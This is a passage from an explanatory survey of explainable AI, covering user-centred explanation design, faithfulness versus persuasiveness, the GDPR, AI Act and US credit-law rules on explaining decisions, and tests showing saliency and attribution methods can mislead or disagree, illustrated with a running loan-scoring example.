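| Performance | How often does the model misjudge people? | The formula does not show this |
| How | How does it score people in general? | The formula |
| Why | Why did I score 40? | No high income and no steady job |
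| Why not | Why did you not approve me? | No high income |
| What if | What if I found a steady job? | A score of 50, still a refusal |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | A high income |
| How to still be this | What could change and still leave me refused? | Finding a steady job |

The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Liao and colleagues discarded 22 of the other 46 because they did not apply to AI products in general. The remaining 24 yielded five new kinds of question, including how the system changes over time and what experience other people have had with it. The researchers had built their categories around existing methods, so the 124 matches show that those methods address questions people ask, but not that they answer them well.

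Practitioners often ranked questions about a particular decision highest, and they struggled with "why not" questions. One had worked on a tool for predicting clothing sales. LIME could show that a product would not sell because it was boot cut, but its static explanation did not show whether a skinny cut would have sold better. Practitioners repeatedly ranked questions about performance last, partly because lay users find accuracy figures hard to interpret.

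The practitioners also valued explanations for what users could do with them. An explanation can tell a supply-chain manager whether a delivery will be late because of the weather, which the manager can do nothing about, or because of a smaller problem that might need only a phone call. A practitioner who worked on a clinical system said that doctors disliked explanations amounting to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it" and wanted help with everything around the decision. Tim Miller proposed something close to this in 2023, suggesting that decision aids offer evidence for and against a person's hypotheses instead of recommending an answer.

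Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they learned about users second-hand, from designers at one company who mostly worked on high-stakes products. A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), turned the question bank into a procedure. A product team starts with its users' questions and uses them to choose explanation techniques, design the interface and evaluate the result. An explanation then succeeds if it answers the user's question. Neither a faithfulness score nor a satisfaction rating is enough on its own to determine whether it does.

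### Explaining the organisation as well as the model

Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, treated "explainable to whom?" as the central question and argued that the answer is seldom one person alone with one machine. They also questioned designing explanations to win acceptance. In one hospital, an AI system decided the order in which radiologists looked at cases, and a mistake could delay an emergency case. They suggested that explanations there might aim to provoke reasonable scepticism, since no model is always right.

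They then worked with others on what they called social transparency, showing users how other people have dealt with a system's advice. *Expanding Explainability* (2021), by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, describes interviews with 29 people who used AI systems or helped to create them. Each participant played a salesperson who had to quote a price for software. An AI system recommended a price and listed the factors behind it, such as costs and sales quotas, and the participant chose a price. The researchers then revealed how many colleagues had received such a recommendation and how many had sold at the recommended price. Finally, they showed the records of three colleagues: who they were, what they had done, when, and why.

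After seeing this, 26 of the 29 lowered their price. The information clearly mattered to them, but the study does not show that it improved their decisions. The sale was imaginary, no comparison group reconsidered the price without seeing the colleagues' records, and the researchers had not designed the interviews as a quantitative test. The researchers also warn that people who can see what others did may follow the crowd or defer to authority when they shouldn't.

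Participants gave good reasons for wanting the context. One seller pointed out that no one expects a machine to know about a client's allegiances. A director of a computer security centre said that "you don't know what the machine doesn't know", so the safest response even to perfect AI is sometimes to do nothing.

Social transparency changes what is explained. A feature attribution explains why the model recommended a price, whereas the colleagues' records help the seller decide whether to follow the recommendation in this case. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) cites as an advantage that designers can add such records without changing the model, even if it is a complete black box. The records would not count as an explanation under the definition by Guidotti and colleagues, which requires an accurate proxy for the decision-maker. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered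 AI* (2026) extends the idea to how work is organised. Employees need time to consider explanations, and a human intermediary may have to convey them to the people affected. At the lender, this could be a loan officer who can answer the applicant's follow-up questions.

### Convincing but false

Herman (2017) argued early on, in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, that a false explanation can pass when explanations are judged by people's reactions. Herman separates descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. When users' expectations are wrong, tests with people can favor explanations that repeat the mistake. This bias could build up over time, because researchers publish and imitate the methods that score best.

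The lender's explanation, "We refused you because you have no steady job", would sound reasonable to most applicants. But it is false, and an applicant who acted on it could find a job, apply again and still be refused. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Ehsan and Riedl's case study shows how this can happen. Sixty people played the video game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and explained their moves aloud. The researchers used more than 2,000 of these explanations to train a neural network to describe an AI player's moves in similar language. They say the method gives up an accurate view of the AI's decision-making for speed. One version of the network had access only to the small area around the frog that the AI player used, while another had access to the whole screen and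 so could mention logs or traffic that had played no part in the AI's decision. Participants generally preferred detailed explanations, which the whole-screen version was meant to produce.

Miller's review contains a partial reply. Miller holds that truth matters, and that selecting causes does not require inventing them. The explanation "your income" leaves out most of what happened at the lender, but it is true, and anyone with the model can check it by changing the income and seeing whether the decision changes. However, Miller also allows that if the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. That concession is much of what makes Herman's objection strong, because the user wants to understand the decision while the designer wants the user to accept it. Herman proposes that researchers first produce the most faithful explanation they can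 and test it without people, then adapt it to its audience, so that they can see how much accuracy the adaptation loses.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, reply that faithfulness is not enough either. They studied models in which one part selects words from a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predicting part receives nothing else. But the selecting part could make the decision itself and encode it in the positions of the selected words. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. For one model trained on film reviews, this classifier predicted the verdict correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

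This does not prove the model used such a signal, but the usual definition of faithfulness does not rule it out. An explanation could meet that definition and still mislead a reader who assumes the meaning of the words drove the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations to be faithful and to match what people will take them to mean. The Shapley shares for the loan, which are accurate but easy to misread, would fail the second requirement.

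Recent work has not settled the dispute. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked ten people how they recognise fake online reviews. A language model then wrote explanations based on the cues these people mentioned, such as whether a review describes real experience in detail. In a test with 166 participants, these explanations did better than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. Naveed and colleagues regard an explanation more as an account good enough for the user's reasoning than as an accurate description of the model. But the cues came from people, and the classifier may have relied on statistical patterns in the wording. If so, the explanations' persuasiveness is a risk as well as an achievement, because users may accept an account that does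 not match how the classifier reached its decision.

Ratings are weak evidence of an explanation's quality. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites older psychological research in which people noticed when an explanation was missing but could be satisfied by one with no real content. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that researchers generally measure the plausibility of a language model's explanation by comparing it with one written by a person, although several explanations may be valid.

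Testing an explanation's faithfulness to the model also requires some of the choices that Miller described. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes conflicts between such tests partly to differences in what an explanation claims about the model and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. For example, "Your lack of a steady job counted against you" is faithful if it compares the applicant's score with the average, but not if it is meant to explain why the lender approved someone else who also had no steady job.

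## Law and policy: explanation as reasons owed to a person, 2016 to 2026

Unless a law requires an explanation, a software designer can choose whether to offer one, and can call it a success if users understand more. If a statute obliges a lender to give reasons for a refusal, an applicant who receives none can complain, and a judge may have to decide whether a particular text counts as an explanation. By the time DARPA's psychologists cited a European "right to an explanation", lawyers had spent years disputing whether Europe had created one.

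### The wording of the GDPR

The dispute concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates how organisations use data about people. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

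Article 22 does not mention explanation. The nearest wording is in Articles 13 to 15, and the word itself is in Recital 71.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | An organisation collects data from the person | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and their significance and likely consequences |
| Article 14 | An organisation gets the data from somewhere else | The same |
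| Article 15 | The person asks for access to the data | The same |
| Article 22(3) | An organisation automates a decision on the basis of contract or consent | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | An organisation makes an automated decision | Those safeguards and "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

A recital is part of a law's preamble, where the legislature gives its reasons for the articles that follow. Only the articles lay down rules, so nobody can enforce a recital by itself. But authorities and courts read the articles in light of the recitals, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to a later EU law.

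The phrase about "logic" predates both the GDPR and DARPA's programme. The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right to know the logic involved in automated processing, but few lawyers noticed it and hardly anyone went to court over it.

### A dispute over whether the right existed

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. They knew that recitals are not law, and relied on the information duties in Articles 13 to 15 and the safeguards in Article 22. They also noted that the GDPR applied directly in every member state and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue, whereas the directive it replaced had left penalties to each country.

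They then asked what it would take to explain an algorithm's decision, and gave a machine-learning researcher's answer. An adequate explanation would at least show how input features relate to predictions, so that someone could tell which features mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority. They considered methods that measure each input's influence a promising way to do this. The paper that made the right to explanation famous thus interpreted "meaningful information about the logic involved" as something close to feature attribution, although the GDPR does not mention features or influence.

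The best-known denial came from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, usually before there is a decision to explain, so the person can learn only how the system works. Article 15 can apply after a decision, but it has the same wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which they took as a sign that it also concerns expected effects rather than decisions already made. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version kept it only in the recital. Wachter and colleagues concluded that people had a limited "right to be informed".

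Wachter and colleagues also argued that a right to explanation, even if it existed, would apply only to decisions that were solely automated and had serious effects. A lender might avoid it by having an employee nominally approve every refusal.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, agreed that no single provision is labelled a right to explanation, but denied that the right was "illusory". They thought both sides had paid too little attention to the wording of Articles 13 to 15. On their reading, the information must be meaningful to the person the data describe, who needs it to use other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system and explaining a decision are as separate as Wachter and colleagues supposed. The lender's formula supports them, since the refusal can be derived from it, but no applicant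 could follow the equivalent derivation for a neural network.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were more interested in whether the right would help than in whether it existed. In their first paper on the subject, they called it "probably not the remedy you are looking for", and they restated the case in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018). They thought meaningful information about an algorithm's logic was more feasible than most people supposed, but that this made things worse by encouraging a "transparency fallacy", the illusion of a remedy. Individual rights in privacy law had long placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people, who have to notice a problem, request the information, understand it and act. *Enslaving the Algorithm* recommends giving more attention to impact assessments, judicial review, repositories of models, and agencies that act on users' behalf.

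A simulation by Goodman and Flaxman supports this doubt, though they ran it for another purpose. In their invented population of 500, white and non-white applicants each had a 95% chance of repaying. The lender approved people only if it was confident that their chance of repaying exceeded 90%. When fewer than 30% of the population were non-white, the lender had too little data to be confident about non-white applicants and refused them all. Each of them could receive an accurate account of their own refusal without learning that the whole group had been refused because it was small. Finding that out would require comparing many cases, which an auditor is much better placed to do than an applicant.

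### Counterfactuals as a legal proposal

With the computer scientist Chris Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a kind of explanation that organisations could give even without a settled legal right to one, and without revealing their models. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) lists four barriers to explaining a model's internal logic: the GDPR contains no binding right to such an explanation, any right would cover few decisions, complex models are hard to explain, and companies want to protect trade secrets. It then gives three aims for an explanation, none of which requires access to that logic: to help the person affected understand the decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what they could change to get a better result.

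The proposed answer is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. To find one, a computer looks for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y is the desired output, x is the person's real data, and d measures how much x′ differs from x. The number λ sets the importance of reaching the desired output. The computer raises it until the result is close enough to y.

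The choice between score and verdict also matters in the loan example. Suppose we set y at 55, the score needed for approval. A high income alone would give the refused applicant 60, and a steady job alone would give 50. Both miss 55 by five points and involve one change, so the formula rates them equally, although only the high income would get the applicant the loan. If we use the verdict instead, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the best answer is "If you had had a high income, we would have approved you," as long as λ is greater than 1.

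That sentence serves the three aims unequally. It tells the applicant what would lead to approval, and it gives grounds for complaint if the lender recorded the income wrongly. But if the applicant thinks it unfair to judge people by income at all, the sentence only confirms that the lender does so. The 2017 paper concedes that counterfactuals may not be enough when people need to understand how a system works, and that they do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess whether it is fair.

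### What the Court of Justice decided

The EU's highest court took up the question in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency claimed a trade secret and lost in court in 2019, but still supplied nothing more. It had already told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

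A Vienna court was asked to enforce the 2019 ruling and appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell CK. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule during the year around CK's own score, so that she could check the information. The court then asked the EU's judges how much of this the GDPR required.

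In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held, citing Recital 71 of the GDPR, that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how an automated decision-making mechanism works and its result. Article 15 requires "meaningful" information, and the sense of that word varies between the GDPR's official languages. Some versions emphasise that the information must be useful or relevant, others that it must be important, and the English and German words can also mean that it must be intelligible. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They decided that the main purpose of the information, in the case of an automated decision, is to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly unless they understand the reasons for it.

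This is close to the reading Selbst and Powles had proposed. The judges found the right in a binding article, using the recital only as an aid, which is how recitals usually have legal effect.

Under the judgment, an organisation also cannot satisfy the duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complete record of a model's computation, which Gilpin and colleagues would count as a perfectly complete explanation, is therefore not an adequate legal one. However complex the process, the organisation must explain which personal data it used and the procedure and principles it "actually applied". For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation,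 though the judges did not use the term, and they left the Vienna court to decide whether it would suffice.

The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of faithfulness. CK had received a favourable score and an unfavourable decision, and the judges held that if the two differed, the agency had to explain how it reached the result it had used. But CK might be unable to check that explanation. If an organisation believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The law therefore separates two jobs that a single explanation often has to do, by giving the person something they can understand and letting an official examine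 the evidence that it is true.

A 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA had already widened the range of cases in which such duties arise. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. A lender that relies heavily on a purchased score cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal.

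### The AI Act, and what applies in December 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two provisions on explanation, and they benefit different people. Article 13 benefits the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system. The company that supplies the system, called the provider, must make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions, including, where applicable, information relevant to explaining the output. This resembles DARPA's idea of explaining a system to its operator.

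Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, but systems that protect critical infrastructure are excluded from the right.

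Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* describes a decision "based mainly" on the system's output. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to explanation. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, takes this to mean in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply when a person can get the explanation under the GDPR. On that reading, the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments leave Article 86 fewer cases to cover than its drafters may have expected.

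The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their dates. On that basis, the right has existed since August. But it depends on a system being "high-risk", and the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

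The amended Article 111 is a further obstacle. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act binds its operator only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. The exceptions are the Act's bans on certain practices and a separate 2030 deadline for public authorities. Read literally, a private lender using a scoring model today owes nobody an explanation under Article 86, and might never owe one if it does not significantly change the design. A court could read the exemption more narrowly, since the amendment's recitals discuss it mainly as a grace period for products on the market. An applicant refused credit in December 2026 would still be much safer relying on the GDPR.

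BEUC has asked for guidelines on Article 86, and worries that without them the right will become a formality. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse. The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 13, but not on Article 86.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, before lenders used neural networks to judge loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to a statement of reasons, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, requires that statement to be specific and include the principal reasons. A lender may not tell an applicant only that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty covers refusals by people as well as by machines, so the European argument over which decisions are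 "solely" automated does not arise.

The duty is otherwise modest. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give the actual reasons, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is enough. The applicant learns which factors mattered but not what would have been sufficient for approval.

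The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. For a model that adds up points, the lender may report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. The two methods can produce different notices. In the loan example, the people who only just pass have a high income and no steady job, so the refused applicant differs from them only in income, and the notice would list income alone. Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant loses points on both income and employment, so the notice could list both. (The formula has a term that combines the two factors, so dividing the points between them requires something like the Shapley shares of −12.5 and −7.5.) A lender could defend either notice, although the second, like the Shapley shares, could mislead the applicant about the value of a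 job.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explicitly applied these rules to AI. It told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and that they may not use a model so opaque that they cannot identify those reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that they are accurate. Later tests found some attribution methods unreliable, which makes this check more important. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau told lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if it was not the real one.

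The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The Act and Regulation B still require specific principal reasons, with no exception for complex models, but lenders no longer have the regulator's public statement of how it would treat a model that nobody can explain. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports the bureau's view that guidance is generally non-binding and creates no substantive rights. It also reports that the bureau was reducing its enforcement work, which may matter more in practice than the withdrawal.

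### One refusal under each law

If the lender refuses the applicant who has neither a high income nor a steady job, each of the laws would lead it to write something rather different.

| Law | Recipient | What the lender or its supplier might write |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | Applicant | "We scored you 40, using your income and employment. We refuse scores below 55. With a high income you would have scored 60 and got the loan. A steady job alone would have given you 50, which is still too low." |
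| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027) | Lender | "Scores depend on income and employment. A steady job adds 10 points without a high income and 30 points with one." |
| AI Act, Article 86 (if it applies) | Applicant | "A scoring system recommended refusal and a loan officer followed its advice. The main element was your income." |
| US credit law | Applicant | "Principal reason: income", or "Principal reasons: income and employment". |

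The GDPR text is the most useful to someone who wants a loan later. It is also the easiest to contest, because it gives the threshold, the data and the effect of each change. The American notice gives far less information, but every refused applicant has a right to the reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Only the Article 86 text mentions the loan officer, whose involvement could not be discovered by analysing the model.

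The lender's own formula is short enough to print in a letter. The Court of Justice objected to "complex" formulas, so it might accept this one, but the plain sentences would probably still better meet the obligation to be easily intelligible.

### Borrowed terms and different meanings

Standards bodies have stayed closer to the researchers' vocabulary. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NISTIR 8312, which sets out four principles for explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes; the intended audience should be able to understand them; they should correctly reflect why the system produced the output; and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. Understanding and accuracy are separate principles, so on NIST's account an unintelligible or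 false explanation still counts as an explanation. For example, "We refused you because you have no steady job" satisfies the first two principles but fails the third if the system refused the applicant for a different reason.

In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification that describes methods for meeting different stakeholders' explainability objectives over an AI system's life. The same committee's 2022 general vocabulary defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. Giving the false sentence about the job would not count as explainability under this definition, because the job was not a factor in the verdict. NIST and ISO agree that truth and intelligibility matter, but ISO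 makes truth part of the definition, while NIST treats it as a separate test. Researchers similarly disagree about whether the audience belongs in the definition.

Neither definition mentions contesting a decision, which the Court of Justice found to be the main purpose of explanation under the GDPR. A developer could follow both documents and still leave an applicant without the information needed to contest a decision. BEUC's paper calls for explanations that help people recognise breaches of the law, such as biased data, missing human oversight or a failure to disclose that a high-risk system was in use. These are facts about the lender's conduct, and an accurate account of the model's calculations would not include them. British guidance published in 2020 by the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute partly adopts this broader view. It lists six types of explanation,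 one of which tells people who is responsible for a system and whom to contact for a human review.

Even within EU law, explanations are meant for different people. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems (2022)* sorts the provisions by the people concerned and the goal. Algorithmic auditing, which official guidelines on the GDPR recommend, is for experts who want to improve a model, while the right of access under Article 15 gives individuals transparency. An auditor could reasonably want the formula that the Court of Justice thought too complex to be an adequate explanation for CK.

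In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Luca Nannini, Agathe Balayn and Adam Leon Smith compared policies and standards from the EU, the US and the UK with research on explanation, and found that the documents often relied on coarse notions of what an explanation is and what it should achieve. They suggest this may be because policymakers mainly saw explanations as a tool for managing risk and had no agreed account of a valid algorithmic explanation to draw on. They recommend that regulation address how to define explanations, whether organisations can feasibly produce them and whether people can use them, and that it hold those who provide explanations accountable for them.

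Under the second reason, researchers are partly to blame, which is fair because in 2023 they could not have supplied a definition that most of them accepted. But a law can work without one. The Court of Justice asked whether CK could understand the decision well enough to contest it, and a judge can apply that test to a counterfactual, a list of factors or a conversation with a loan officer. The test is demanding, because the explanation must be useful to the person and, given the words "actually applied", also true. It is also slow to apply. CK won her case in Austria in 2019 and was still trying to enforce the ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025.

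## Do explanations describe the model? Tests and objections from 2018

The Court of Justice told organisations to explain the principles they "actually applied" to a person's data, which assumes that they can identify them. Machine-learning researchers had made a similar assumption when they presented post-hoc methods as a way to learn why a model produced a particular output. LIME gave this some support by revealing that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow. But Ribeiro and colleagues had created that fault deliberately, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. In ordinary use, nobody has a correct explanation of a neural network against which to check a method's explanation. From 2018, researchers looked for indirect tests, such as whether an explanation changes when the model does.

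### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images. It highlights the pixels that supposedly led a network to its answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how sensitive the network's output is to a small change in each pixel. By 2018 researchers had invented many refinements, often guided by how convincing the pictures looked.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if that learning disappears. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing from training remained. In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise them. This network gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images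 but did no better than chance on new ones. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed as the weights became random, and the same was true of Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that finds outlines in a picture without a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird", even if the network has learned nothing about birds.

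Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one. The bird was still visible in its maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several layers, but the signs showing which pixels counted for and against the answer changed almost as soon as the randomization began. According to them, the bird remains visible because such methods roughly multiply the gradient by the image itself, which shows through even when the gradient is noise.

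These tests can rule out a method for some purposes, but a method that passes may still be wrong, because a map can change with the model without describing it correctly. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their paper would lead to more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) justified that caution by finding that the results depend on the images and the task. When the researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. They also pointed out that nobody knows what the "correct" saliency maps are.

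### Missed bias and conflicting explanations

An organisation might well use a biased model and prefer not to reveal it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, studied this risk using data on criminal defendants, American communities and German loan applicants. They built classifiers that decided by race or gender alone, and showed that LIME and SHAP could still produce explanations that made them look harmless. Both methods rely on how a model behaves on artificial variations of a case, and it may behave differently on real people.

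The experiment means that a regulator can't clear a lender of discrimination based on such explanations. Comparing the lender's decisions on real applicants would be a more direct check. The experiment does not show how often explanations of honestly built models miss a bias.

Explanations can also conflict when nobody is trying to deceive. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded if two methods chose different top features, put them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs, but not if the raw numbers differed, which nearly all of them considered incomparable. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a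 loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the amount of disagreement varied widely. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches of photographs in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, ranked individual pixels in almost unrelated orders, with a correlation of 0.001. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

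The researchers showed pairs of explanations of one network's predictions about criminal defendants to 25 participants from universities and companies. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the times it appeared and gradient multiplied by input only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. In another third, participants said that an explanation matched their intuition, which amounts to choosing by plausibility.

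The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or gave no way to resolve disagreements. It comes from only 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with a later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which many respondents also could not check an explanation's quality.

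*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, but takes no position on whether the explanations are right. More agreement would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Five correct answers about one loan

Methods can disagree even when none of them has failed. All the numbers below correctly describe the lender's formula. The applicant is again the one with neither a high income nor a steady job, who scored 40.

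| Question | Method | Income | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the applicant score less than the average of 60? | Shapley shares | −12.5 | −7.5 |
| Why less than someone with both, who scores 90? | Shapley shares | −30 | −20 |
| Why less than someone with only a steady job, who scores 50? | Shapley shares | 0 | −10 |
| How much would each add to this applicant's score, one at a time? | Linear fit close to the applicant | 20 | 10 |
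| How much does each add on average across all four kinds of applicant? | Linear fit to all four, weighted equally | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley shares depend on the baseline, or comparison group. If the baseline is someone with both a high income and a steady job, taking away the income first lowers the score from 90 to 50, a loss of 40. Taking away the job first lowers the score to 60, and taking away the income then lowers it by another 20. The mean loss due to income is therefore 30, and the same steps give 20 for the job. If the baseline is instead someone with only a steady job, the job is the only difference from the applicant, so it receives all ten points. This makes the job the top feature, although income comes first in every other row. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed would have called this a disagreement.

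The slopes of a linear fit depend on the neighbourhood, which is the set of cases counted and the weight each one gets. A high income adds 20 points for someone without a steady job and 40 for someone with one, so a fit to all four cases gives the average, 30. A fit close to the applicant, who has no steady job, gives 20. Although the wide fit describes applicants in general and the comparison with someone who has both a high income and a steady job divides up the gap between two people, they give the same effect sizes because they average the same effects.

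Part of the disagreement comes from the last term of the formula, 20HS, which makes the value of a job depend on income. Without that term, a high income would add 20 points and a job 10 for everyone, and both fits would report those numbers. This is consistent with Krishna and colleagues' finding that methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a simpler model. The Shapley shares would still depend on the baseline. They would be −20 and −10 against someone with both a high income and a job, but −10 and −5 against the average. Improving the method can't settle which pair to report, because that depends on what the applicant wants explained.

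### What attribution cannot reveal

Often the applicant wants to know what would happen if something changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular methods can be no better than guessing at such questions. Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the model's output and the baseline, a property Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

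A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose a lender scores people only on annual income. The baseline is a person who earns €20,000 and scores 40, and the applicant earns €30,000 and scores 50. Under completeness, the attribution for income must be +10. It is +10 whether the score keeps rising above €30,000 or starts to fall, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether earning more would help.

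The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Take any two ways a model might behave when one input changes near the applicant's value, such as rising and falling. Some models behave in one way and some in the other but receive the same attribution for that input. Any test that relies on the attribution alone must therefore satisfy

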